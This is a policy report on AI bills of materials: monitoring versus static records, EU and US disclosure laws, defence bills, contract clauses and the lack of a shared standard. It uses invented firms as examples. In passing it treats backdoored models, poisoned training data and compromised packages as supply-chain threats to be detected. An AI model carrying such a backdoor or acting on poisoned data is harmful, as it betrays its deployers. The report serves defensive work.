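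*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) recommends tying each approval to the exact content, so that any change cancels it, and checking everything periodically. A buyer could save effort by rechecking only the components that change most, since the most active 5% of MCP servers accounted for 61% of the changes in the study of 19,099, but the paper found that choosing servers by their history of changes leaves too many stale descriptions unchecked.

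Fenwick can record only what it can see, however often it regenerates the record. If Northfield updates its model without telling Fenwick, Fenwick's next record will repeat the old information. Records can also miss components that are present only briefly. Radanliev and colleagues point out that libraries fetched while a program runs can differ from one run to the next, even if the specification is identical. The malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026 were on PyPI for about two and a half hours. An agent that installed one and then shut down might not appear in that day's record or the next.

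The alternative is to keep a static record of what the system should contain and monitor what it does. Zhang and colleagues suggest software that detects when a running system deviates from its bill of materials. If the record for the claims assistant listed four outside addresses and the assistant contacted a fifth, the insurer would get an alert. *AgentBound* goes further and blocks whatever the permissions don't allow. When permissions keep changing, such as access to a different folder, it asks for consent at each run. People could tire of this and agree without reading.

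Monitoring costs more to operate, because somebody has to store the logs and investigate the alerts. The logs would also contain customers' claims, so they would need protection. The insurer can monitor only its own side of the connection. If Northfield changed the model's weights, or the pricing tool began to return false prices, the assistant would still contact the expected addresses. Monitoring also misses dangerous permissions that the agent hasn't used yet, though a static record would show them.

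Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same system. For agents, a static list of permitted tools and actions, with monitoring against it, looks like the better choice as long as Fenwick issues a new list whenever it changes the permissions. For the hosted model, the insurer would also need change notices and regular statistical tests. Friedman and Leiserson consider run-time techniques promising but too immature to require for every AI system, so a buyer who wants them now will probably have to negotiate for them.

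## What laws, regulators and contracts require

The less the law requires suppliers to disclose, the more a buyer has to negotiate for. None of the main EU and US rules requires an AIBOM by name, and the G7 list of fields is voluntary. Several rules require some of the information an AIBOM would contain, but it usually goes to a regulator or a government department rather than to other buyers.

### Who receives the record

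Two US rules on ordinary software show how much it matters who receives a software bill of materials (SBOM). *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes both. The first is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Since March 2023, it has required makers of "cyber devices" (roughly, medical devices with software that can connect to the internet) to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM when they apply to sell a device. The FDA may refuse to accept the application if the SBOM is deficient.

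The Commerce Department chose a weaker rule for connected cars, where it bans certain hardware and software with links to China or Russia. Its draft would have made importers and manufacturers submit an SBOM, or a similar list of hardware, every year. Commenters objected that the information was sensitive. Under the final rule, in effect since 17 March 2025, companies only have to certify that they investigated their supply chains. They must also keep the supporting documents, which may but don't have to include an SBOM, and hand them over on request.

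Both rules govern what the government receives. Section 524B gives a hospital no right to the SBOM of a medical device it buys.

Suppose again that researchers find a backdoor in model A, the base model behind the insurer's claims assistant. If Fenwick Software has to keep a file for a regulator, it must find out what its product contains, so it can search the file and warn its customers. After an incident, the regulator can ask for the file and check whether Fenwick did what it claims. But the insurer has no record, so it can't search or check anything itself. The regulator can't easily search on the insurer's behalf, because it would first have to work out which suppliers to ask.

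| Cyber use | Supplier keeps a file and shows it on request | Supplier files a record with the regulator | Supplier delivers a record to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a bad component before purchase | The buyer can't do this | The regulator can refuse the product | The buyer can refuse the product |
| Noticing an altered file | Only an investigator can, if the file has hashes | The regulator can, if it also obtains the product's files | The buyer can, if the record has hashes |
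| Finding affected systems after a warning | Each supplier can search its own files | The regulator can search many products, if the records are machine-readable | The buyer can search, and can match the result to its own servers |
| Establishing what went wrong | The regulator can, after asking | The regulator can | The buyer can, but may need the supplier's logs as well |

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

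The EU's AI Act places its heaviest documentation duties on the providers of high-risk systems. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness.

Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. It must keep the file for ten years and show it to national authorities on request. Annex IV lists the required contents, some of which would also belong in an AIBOM. The provider must give the versions of relevant software, explain how it used or modified any pre-trained systems from other companies, and describe the training data's provenance and main characteristics. It must also describe how it selected, labelled and cleaned the data, and what cybersecurity measures it took.

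Annex IV doesn't require a hash or a machine-readable format, though. Fenwick could cover the point about pre-trained systems by stating in a paragraph that it fine-tuned a model from Northfield Laboratory. An inspector would learn from this where model B came from, but a program searching the file for model A's hash would find nothing.

Article 13 requires the provider to give the buyer separate instructions for use. These cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and cybersecurity and, where appropriate, relevant information about the training data. Morgan Lewis calls them "SBOM-type disclosures", which seems too generous, because a provider can write complete instructions without listing the system's components. The firm more plausibly suggests that the G7 fields could help companies prepare their Annex IV files. It also expects EU regulators to issue guidance on these duties, possibly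 drawing on the G7 list. Such guidance could bring parts of an AIBOM into European practice without a new law.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), that law took effect on 27 July and moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. A provider that breaks the rules can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for misleading an authority is €7.5 million or 1%.

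Even then, the two invented products would probably not count as high-risk. The Act's list includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, but not AI that handles claims. A tool that drafts discharge letters is probably not on the list either, unless it qualifies as a medical device.

### General-purpose models

Model A falls under a different part of the AI Act if it can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 53 covers the providers of general-purpose models and has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

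Northfield would have to keep documentation that follows Annex XI and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The documentation covers the model's design, its training process, the computing power and energy used, and the provenance of its data. Northfield would also have to give the shorter set of facts listed in Annex XII to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. Fenwick would learn the model's architecture, number of parameters and licence, the software versions it needs, and the type and provenance of its training data. This is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring a record that is passed down the supply chain.

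Fenwick needn't pass it on to the insurer, because the insurer only uses the finished product. Fenwick could in principle become a model provider itself by fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, however, the modification must, as a rule of thumb, use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Fine-tuning on a few thousand insurance claims would use far less.

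The Act also has a large exemption for open models. If Northfield releases A under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights and basic technical details, it does not have to provide the Annex XI file or the Annex XII information, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Many models on public hubs could qualify for the exemption, so Fenwick might be entitled to less information about a model it can download than about one it rents. Outsiders can hash and inspect an open model's files, which partly makes up for this.

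All providers, including those with open models, must publish a summary of their training content. In the AI Office's template, providers list the large public datasets they used and the web domains from which they took the most material. The summary is the only AI Act document that directly helps the insurer. If somebody found poisoned text in a well-known dataset, the insurer could look for that dataset in Northfield's summary. The summary might not show which copy Northfield used, and it might omit a small dataset.

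The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes into more detail. The code is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with Article 53. Its documentation form has entries for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a hash, and for any earlier general-purpose models the model is derived from. These entries make the form more like an AIBOM than the annexes are, although people fill it in by hand and the code doesn't require SPDX or CycloneDX.

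Signatories also promise to answer integrators' requests for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. That deadline is reasonable for a company planning a product, but it would be far too long during an attack like those on LiteLLM.

The AI Act lets the Commission fine model providers from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

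### The SBOM duty in the Cyber Resilience Act

A separate EU law on the security of connected products, the Cyber Resilience Act, does require an SBOM. From 11 December 2027, anyone who sells hardware or software in the EU that can connect to a device or network must draw one up in a common, machine-readable format. This will apply to the claims assistant if Fenwick sells it as software that customers install. Software that customers only use through a website is largely exempt.

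The SBOM must include at least the top-level dependencies. If the claims assistant used a package that depended on LiteLLM, Fenwick could list the package, leave out LiteLLM and still comply. The Act also doesn't specifically require models or datasets in the SBOM, so Fenwick could arguably omit model B.

Fenwick doesn't have to give the SBOM to the insurer either. It keeps the SBOM with its technical documentation, and market surveillance authorities can demand it if they need it to check compliance. If Fenwick chooses to share the SBOM with users, it must tell them where to find it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

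The Act's reporting duties may be more useful to buyers. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to send a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours. It must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and any measures they can take. The insurer would then get a warning even without a record to search. But the warning depends on Fenwick noticing the problem, and a backdoor in a model's weights may not always count as a vulnerability under the Act.

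### What US agencies ask of their suppliers

The US federal government has mostly acted through its own purchasing. The May 2021 executive order that led to the first SBOM elements also led the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, to issue memoranda M-22-18 and M-23-16. These required agencies to obtain suppliers' attestations that they developed their software securely, and to obtain SBOMs where appropriate.

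OMB cancelled both in January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05. Each agency now decides what to ask for, based on its own risk assessment. An agency can still require an SBOM in a contract, but there is no longer a government-wide duty with a common deadline and form. The executive order itself remains in force. Ngo cites M-26-05 as requiring organisations to track components with SBOMs. This is hard to reconcile with Morgan Lewis's more detailed account of the sequence, in which the memorandum withdrew a mandate.

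Agencies have to collect some documentation on language models, but for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity. Memorandum M-26-04 of 11 December 2025, which implements an executive order against "woke AI", requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

The Pentagon issued its own guidance and contract templates in October 2026. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, contractors may have to provide an acceptable-use policy, documentation of the model or system, resources for users and a way to report outputs that seem to break the rules. If the use is risky enough, officials may also ask about training, evaluations, content moderation and safeguards. The guidance also covers subcontractors. Officials can adapt the template wording to each purchase, so suppliers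 may have to disclose quite different things.

A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output. The templates make compliance a material term of the contract, so the department has grounds to act against a supplier that doesn't correct a violation. Some of this information could help a security team. For example, if an official asked Fenwick detailed questions about training data, the answer might name dataset D. But the information is meant for judging what a model writes, and a contractor could supply a good model card and an evaluation report without including any hashes.

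Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security, according to Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes how developers may share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access. This is voluntary, so a developer that declines breaks no disclosure rule.

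The order also calls for a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. Buyers lack a common source of warnings about compromised models, and the clearinghouse might eventually become one if it publishes warnings in a form that software can match with records.

### Defence laws and proposals

Congress addresses AI security most directly in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defence policy. The fiscal year 2026 version became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must cover attacks through model files, tampering with models and supply chain attacks. A report to Congress on the department's practices was due by 31 August.

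*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) would affect suppliers more. It requires the Secretary to develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires, including its weights, source code and training data, and then to make contractors follow it. The framework must address supply chain risks such as counterfeit parts and poisoned data. The department must weigh these risks against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, the requirements are likely to reach companies through the Pentagon's purchasing rules and its existing cybersecurity certification programme.

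Neither section mentions a bill of materials. The Pentagon could require contractors to supply one, since the risk of poisoned data is hard to manage without knowing which data a supplier used. But Congress set a deadline only for a progress report, not for the framework or the contract rules.

In June 2026, a member of the House of Representatives proposed an amendment for the 2027 act that comes much closer to an AIBOM mandate. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026) would bar the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending a contract for goods or services that use AI unless the contractor first submits an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". The record would have to be machine-readable and detailed enough for the department to assess newly found vulnerabilities quickly. The contractor would have to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request.

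For each dataset, the amendment lists the same 12 facts that Friedman and Leiserson propose in their IST memo. Eight of the nine model fields also match. Bynum adds a good deal to these, including the permissions of AI agents, the configuration of MCP tools, the data a model reads while it runs, and the underlying hardware and cloud services. These additions would cover several things that change after a supplier writes a static record.

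Friedman and Leiserson advise against writing the fields into law, and the amendment shows why. It has no minimum contract value, so it could apply to an office program with a minor AI feature. It also has no provision for known unknowns. If Fenwick built a product on a closed model and Northfield refused to reveal the data's lineage, Fenwick couldn't complete the record. The Pentagon would then have to accept "unknown" or reject the product.

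An amendment like this becomes part of the bill only if the House Rules Committee allows a vote on it and the House adopts it. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The article mentions a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department. It does not mention a bill of materials, but it covers only a few of the bill's provisions.

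The 2027 act was still not law in mid-November. A Senate vote to begin debate failed in July, and congressional staff began reconciling the House bill with the Senate committee's version in September. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), published on 17 November, considers floor action unlikely before December. It expects the act to pass eventually, probably after negotiators remove or change some partisan House provisions. The main disputes are total spending and the conflict with Iran, and it doesn't list AI records as a major issue. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the act and the defence spending bill at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

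Another proposal, S. 5601, concerns the security of the AI companies themselves. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on 29 September 2026. It would cover companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that the company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did.

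These contractors would report their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and any suspected theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. They would have to confirm every 90 days that the information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

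Under the bill, the Pentagon would receive warnings about suppliers but no records of where it uses their models. The Senate Armed Services Committee has yet to approve the bill.

### What a contract can add

A private buyer that wants its own copy of a record will usually have to ask for it in the contract. *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance* (July 2026), from the law firm Foley, sets out the clauses that the firm recommends to manufacturers. Its example is a factory inspection tool that begins to miss defects after the vendor updates the model. The cause could be an attack, a flawed component or an ordinary decline in the model's performance, and without the right clauses the manufacturer may be unable to find out which. Foley sells advice on such contracts and cites no case in which the clauses helped, but its reasoning mostly applies to the insurer too.

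The contract should first define what the vendor must disclose at the start. Foley calls for disclosure of the models, datasets or categories of data, software, outside services and update mechanisms. The insurer should also name the fields it needs for security, because a contract that asks only for "an AIBOM" could produce a record written for another purpose, which may lack them. Ngo notes that an organisation preparing for regulatory compliance may need licences and data-usage rights, while one concerned with vulnerabilities may need file hashes and library versions.

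Some vendors will refuse to reveal everything. Foley suggests that they could put the information in escrow, where a neutral party holds it and releases it under agreed conditions. They could also submit to an outside security review, or disclose more to a few people under stricter confidentiality. With escrow, the insurer would have to make sure the release conditions include a warning about a component. Otherwise it might have to wait for a lawsuit to see the information.

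The vendor should also have to update the record after retraining the model, switching components or changing important datasets. Foley wants notice of material changes before they reach production systems. Fenwick can promise this for its own changes but not for those Northfield makes to a hosted model. A vendor might also decide that a new system prompt or a more compressed copy of the model isn't a "material" change, so the insurer would do better to list such changes in the contract.

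Foley recommends that vendors guarantee their records are materially accurate and complete, and notify customers of compromised components. If wrong documentation contributes to a failure, the buyer should be able to audit the vendor and require its cooperation. This gives the vendor a reason to check what it writes. However, an audit right that begins only after a failure can't catch a false entry beforehand. The insurer could ask for the right to compare a sample of entries with the real files each year, though Fenwick may charge for this.

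A flow-down clause obliges the vendor to impose the same terms on its own suppliers. Fenwick would need such a clause in its contract with Harrow Claims Services, which supplied dataset D, or it couldn't promise the insurer anything about that data. Flow-down clauses work only where there is a contract to negotiate. Fenwick downloaded model A from a public hub under standard licence terms, so Northfield has no reason to accept new duties. A small vendor that rents a model from one of the largest laboratories will probably have to accept that laboratory's terms too. Article 25 of the AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems some support by requiring their suppliers to agree in writing to provide the necessary information and help. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

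Finally, the parties need to keep evidence. If the assistant approves a fraudulent claim in March and the insurer notices in September, the insurer will want the record, the model files and the update history from March. A vendor that overwrites the record with each release may no longer have them. Foley therefore wants contracts to cover how long the vendor keeps its records, how often it updates them and how an independent party can verify them. It warns that a vendor's own statements may not be enough for major litigation, a regulator's examination or a forensic investigation. A signature with a reliable timestamp would at least show that nobody rewrote the record after the dispute began.

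The parties agree on the penalty, such as damages or the right to end the contract. Morgan Lewis points out that voluntary guidance can become important in practice when customers put it into contracts or insurers add it to their questionnaires. The firm says such guidance might also affect what counts as reasonable care, but it cites no court that has applied the G7 list in this way.

### The rules compared

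| Instrument | Who must disclose what | To whom, and in what form | From | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers: technical documentation under Annex IV, and instructions for use | Documentation to authorities on request; instructions to deployers; no machine-readable format required | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers: Annex XI file, Annex XII information and a training summary | Authorities on request; integrators; the public for the summary, on a template | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
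| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers: an SBOM with at least the top-level dependencies | Authorities on request; machine-readable | 11 December 2027 | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| Section 524B | Makers of "cyber devices": an SBOM | The FDA, with the application | March 2023 | The FDA may refuse the application |
| US connected vehicle rule | Importers and manufacturers: proof of supply chain checks, which may include an SBOM | The Commerce Department; certification, with documents on request | 17 March 2025 | The rule prohibits certain transactions |
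| M-26-04 and the Pentagon templates | Suppliers of language models: usage policy, model documentation and user resources, sometimes more | The purchasing agency; contract documents | Agencies had to update procedures by 11 March 2026; templates from October 2026 | Contract remedies |
| M-26-05 | Whatever each agency decides to require | The purchasing agency | January 2026 | Depends on the contract |
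| Executive Order 14409 | Developers may share certain new models | The federal government; voluntary | 2 June 2026 | None for declining to share |
| 2026 NDAA, sections 1512 and 1513 | No bill of materials; contractors will have to follow a security framework | The Pentagon; form not yet set | No date for contractors | Not specified |
| Bynum's amendment | Contractors whose goods or services use AI: a detailed AIBOM | The Pentagon; machine-readable, with updates within 48 hours of a request | Proposal | No contract |
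| S. 5601 | Large AI contractors: security practices and incidents | The Pentagon; reports, recertified every 90 days | Proposal; rules due within 180 days of enactment | Not yet law |
| Private contract on Foley's model | The vendor: an AIBOM, model provenance and updates | The buyer; form set by the contract | Date of the contract | As agreed, such as damages or termination |

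## Why a shared standard has not been adopted

Any buyer can ask for an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) in a contract, but each buyer then has to define what it means by the term. Many groups have proposed a shared standard, and none has won general acceptance. Better drafting could fix part of the problem, but it can't do much about suppliers who want to keep their training data secret or who see no reason to pay for records that mainly help their customers.

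### No agreed floor and no shared vocabulary

Friedman and Leiserson place the gap in what they call the specification layer, between policy and technology. Governments have called for transparency, and SPDX and CycloneDX have fields for most of the relevant facts, but nobody has settled which fields a supplier must fill in. Buyers therefore can't make precise requests, and toolmakers have to guess what to build. Some companies will probably collect too little data, while others pay for data that does little to reduce risk.

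Agreement on a minimum standard may be closer than this suggests. The G7 and IST lists both include a model's name, version, identifier, hash, licence and maker. A standard with only those fields would be limited, and it wouldn't let the insurer trace model B back to model A. But NTIA's first list for software was also limited, and people still built tools around it.

Agreeing on vocabulary is a harder problem. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, Friedman said he liked a lot of the G7 clusters but found many of them "hard to measure or even hard to define" across organisations. Friedman and Leiserson think some fields might need their own standards process. Several papers address how to reconcile even the names of software packages, which look simple.

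The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives some idea of what careful definitions can achieve. Its researchers score large AI developers on 100 indicators, each with a definition, notes and an example of a good answer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier editions rewarded vague answers by giving a point for almost any clear description of what a model could do. In the new edition, companies are asked which capabilities they specifically optimised for. Two researchers independently scored each of 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and they disagreed on 138, or about one in ten. That is a decent result, but they belonged to the team that wrote the definitions, and suppliers reading 50 definitions for the first time would probably agree less often.

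The usual reply is to leave the difficult fields for later. People who worked on SBOMs had a motto, "crawl, then walk, then run". But a field left out at the start can stay out for years. Hashes were missing from the software list in 2021 and were added only in 2026.

### Many efforts at once

Several groups are working on AIBOMs in parallel:

| Effort | Who runs it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
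| SPDX | The Linux Foundation | A data format |
| CycloneDX | OWASP and Ecma International | A data format |
| OWASP AIBOM Project | Volunteers at OWASP | Work on AI inventories and open-source tools |
| AIBOM initiative of the OWASP GenAI Project | A separate group at OWASP | Work on similar questions |
| TAIBOM | A working group of Techworks, a UK trade association | A method for suppliers to sign claims about components |
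| SBOM for AI | The G7 cybersecurity agencies | A voluntary list of fields |
| SBOM for AI Tiger Team | A community group convened through CISA | A description of what people could use the records for |

Many of these efforts serve different purposes and can be used together. Fenwick Software could take its fields from the G7 list, write them in CycloneDX with an OWASP tool and sign the result. But it would have to work out how to combine them, and another vendor might do so differently. Friedman and Leiserson also complain that the G7 agencies drew up their list without broad input from the people who would have to use it. Zhang and colleagues see the same fragmentation across bills of materials for software, hardware, AI and cloud services, and a buyer of an AI product may need all of these.

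Fragmentation can greatly increase the work of exchanging records. Suppose 50 suppliers sell to the same 20 buyers, and each supplier's records and each buyer's software use a different layout. Every supplier-buyer pair then needs a mapping, a set of rules for translating one layout into the other, which makes 1,000 mappings in total. With a common schema, each party needs only one mapping, between its own system and the schema, which makes 70.

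```
Without a common schema:   50 × 20 = 1,000 mappings
With a common schema:      50 + 20 =    70 mappings
```

The 1,000 is a maximum because it assumes that every buyer deals with every supplier. If each buyer dealt with only five suppliers, they would need 100 mappings without a schema, and a schema would save only 30. The illustration also leaves out the work of agreeing on and maintaining a schema, and it treats all mappings as equally difficult. Most importantly, a schema can't supply missing information. If Northfield Laboratory won't reveal its training data, that information will still be missing after all 70 mappings are made.

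By the same arithmetic, the rivalry between SPDX and CycloneDX probably matters less than people might expect. If each supplier wrote in one of the two formats and each buyer could read both, they would need 50 + 40 = 90 mappings, only 20 more than with a single format. That count holds only if suppliers fill in the same fields and mean the same things by them, so agreeing on the fields matters much more than choosing a format.

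### Suppliers pay and buyers benefit

Suppose a good AIBOM costs Fenwick €30,000 a year and saves each of its 50 customers €1,000 in staff time (both figures are invented). The customers together gain €50,000, so the record is worth making. But Fenwick loses €30,000 unless it can raise its price or win extra business. The volunteer who compresses models for a hub has no customers to charge.

Friedman and Leiserson reply that suppliers benefit too, because a company that knows its own components can choose them better and notice when too many of its products rely on the same source. Buyers can also insist on SBOMs. In a Sonatype survey reported in BetaNews' *Supply chain worries drive adoption of SBOMs*, 60% of respondents said they already required the businesses they work with to maintain an SBOM, and another 37% said they would in future. Sonatype sells tools for managing software supply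 chains, and 97% is hard to believe for companies in general. A supplier can also maintain an SBOM without showing it to anyone.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) offers better evidence that buyers matter. The four scored companies that mainly sell to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine for "upstream" information, meaning the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model. IBM, which scored 95 out of 100 overall, explains part of the gap, but by a rough calculation the other three still averaged about four times as many points as the rest.

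Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes the differences in transparency between companies mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not to incentives across the industry. Business customers may well ask harder questions than consumers do, but four companies are very little evidence that this makes suppliers more transparent. One company declined to take part because it considered this type of transparency inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses.

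### How much large developers disclose

In the latest edition of the index, published in December 2025, 13 companies averaged just under 41 points out of 100. They did worst on the 34 upstream indicators, 20 of which concern data, with an average of 9.2 and a median of 6. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero on these indicators, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most three points each. Wan and colleagues found only one upstream fact that a large majority of companies disclosed, the name of their computing provider.

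Nearly half the companies also disclosed too little about their flagship model's lineage to earn the point for it. The indicator requires a developer to name the models from which its own model derives, including any model it learned from by distillation. It is one of four indicators on basic information about the model, and Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points on any of the four.

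The index wasn't designed for cybersecurity, so the scores are only a rough guide to what an AIBOM would contain. Some upstream points are for facts like water use or the developer's organisation chart, which wouldn't help a security team. The data questions mostly cover the five largest sources of each type, so a company could get full marks without naming a small dataset that contained 250 poisoned documents.

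The average fell from 58 in 2024, which Wan and colleagues describe as a deterioration. The comparison is unreliable because 55 of the 100 indicators are new, only nine are unchanged, and the companies aren't all the same. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, and the researchers had to compile six of the 13 reports themselves.

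Companies that publish their models' weights don't necessarily publish much else. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although anyone can download their models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The report's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code. Publishing all three is evidently possible, at least for a publicly funded developer with fewer commercial secrets to protect.

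### Disclosing less than everything

There are several ways to give buyers useful information without publishing the training data. Suppose researchers find poisoned text in a public dataset, and the insurer wants to know whether Northfield used that dataset to train model A.

The record could mark A's training data as a known unknown, which warns the insurer but doesn't answer its question. Similarly, a company can now earn a point in the transparency index by stating that it lacks a fact and naming the party it depends on for it. This tells the reader whom to ask, which helps when the gap is accidental but not much when the supplier is withholding the fact. Friedman and Leiserson count on customer pressure to change this, but if all the leading developers leave the same field unknown, buyers can't punish any of them by switching to another.

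Northfield could instead show the full list to a regulator or an auditor, which the EU's AI Act already requires some developers to do in a limited form. After the warning, an auditor with an up-to-date list could search it and tell Northfield's customers "yes" or "no". The insurer would get the answer it needs, and Northfield's competitors would learn very little. But somebody would have to pay the auditor to be available at short notice, and an auditor that held such lists for several laboratories would be an attractive target for thieves. A regulator that sees the list only on request couldn't answer quickly.

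Northfield could also sign an attestation about one property of the data. Friedman and Leiserson cite a precedent in US hardware law, a rule that requires government contractors to certify that they don't use components from three specific Chinese companies. They don't have to hand over a full list of parts. Northfield could similarly attest that no dataset with a certain hash went into model A. The wording matters because a filtered copy of the poisoned dataset would have a different hash, so the statement could be true and still mislead.

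An attestation suits questions that buyers can ask in advance, such as whether a model was trained on customers' private data. Each newly discovered attack raises a new question, so Northfield would have to check its records and sign a new attestation. Friedman and Leiserson note that contract law and penalties for false claims can deter lying, but only if the requirement is clear enough for a court to apply.

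During the response to an attack, a quick answer from an auditor seems more useful than an acknowledged gap in the information, and more trustworthy than the developer's own attestation. But the auditor's answer and the attestation both depend on the developer having a complete list.

### Agreement first or a mandate first

Friedman and Leiserson argue that neither agreement nor legal pressure will work alone. If experts negotiate a standard that no customer is demanding, companies may dismiss it as an "academic exercise" and stop sending people to the meetings. Without a deadline, the talks could drag on while AI keeps changing. But if governments require AIBOMs before anyone has agreed on the contents, each agency may write its own version. Suppliers would then have to present much the same data in several ways, and might fight the rules instead of helping to improve them.

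Their model legal text therefore links the two:

1. Government contractors start by keeping an inventory of every component in the AI systems they supply, including models, datasets, tools and services. The inventory has to be good enough for them to assess newly found risks promptly. They may keep it as an AIBOM but don't have to, and they also need a machine-readable SBOM.
2. Within 540 days, a government official finalises minimum elements for an AIBOM, with help from a working group drawn from industry, universities and civil society.
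3. Within another 180 days, the official has the purchasing rules changed so that contracts for AI systems require an AIBOM with those elements.

The inventory doesn't need an agreed format because it stays inside the company. Friedman and Leiserson compare it to a security standard for the payment card industry, which requires companies to list their custom software and its third-party components but doesn't prescribe how. Contractors would learn which facts are easy to obtain as they build their inventories, and the working group could use that experience. Contractors would also have a reason to join the group, because they would know a binding rule was coming.

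The plan has weaknesses, some of which its authors admit. Customers can't see an internal inventory, so at first they would have to rely on the contractor's word that it exists and is adequate. The official also has to finish the document by the 540-day deadline, even if the group hasn't reached a consensus. The plan is slow, too. If Congress passed such a law at the start of 2027, the deadline for changing the purchasing rules would fall in late December 2028. Friedman and Leiserson recommend that an independent civil society organisation lead the process. Their employer, IST, might be a candidate, since it is a non-profit that convenes technology and policy experts.

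The clearest proposal for an immediate mandate is Bynum's amendment to the US defence bill, which uses IST's fields but skips the process that IST wants to come first. The best argument for requiring records early is that every system bought in the meantime arrives without one, and reconstructing it later is difficult. Wan and colleagues offer some support from outside the AIBOM debate, since they don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics they score and suggest that policymakers consider intervening. Simberkoff's SC Media commentary puts more weight on buyers who ask for records and engineers who keep them current.

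Outright industry opposition to any AIBOM rule is harder to find, perhaps because no such rule is close to taking effect. But companies have resisted similar demands, such as the yearly SBOM in the draft US rule for connected cars. Adobe, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part in the transparency index. Companies that declined gave reasons such as having no time or not being an AI developer. These refusals suggest that many firms won't volunteer this information, though refusing a voluntary questionnaire isn't the same as opposing a law.

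A compromise would be to require a few settled fields now, such as a model's name, version, maker, hash and parent model, and to accept "unknown" as an answer. Suppliers could comply without waiting for 540 days of negotiations, but they might treat the short list as the most they can be required to disclose.

### The SBOM precedent

Friedman and Leiserson base much of their case on how SBOMs developed. According to Zhang and colleagues, NTIA began working on SBOMs in July 2018, three years before it published the minimum elements. It ran an open process in which software companies, security researchers and open-source developers worked out what an SBOM should contain. Friedman and Leiserson mention two signs of its influence: more than 24 suppliers of SBOM tools signed up to present at a CISA event in 2024, and one tracker listed 88 standards and regulations related to SBOMs by June 2026.

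This is partly Friedman's account of his own work, and the open process was not the only reason for its success. The minimum elements appeared two months after the executive order of May 2021, which gave suppliers to the US government a strong reason to pay attention. In an interview for RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), Friedman describes the sequence as voluntary conversations followed by regulation. That fits IST's plan fairly well, but it is only one case, and ordinary software had no equivalent of secret training data.

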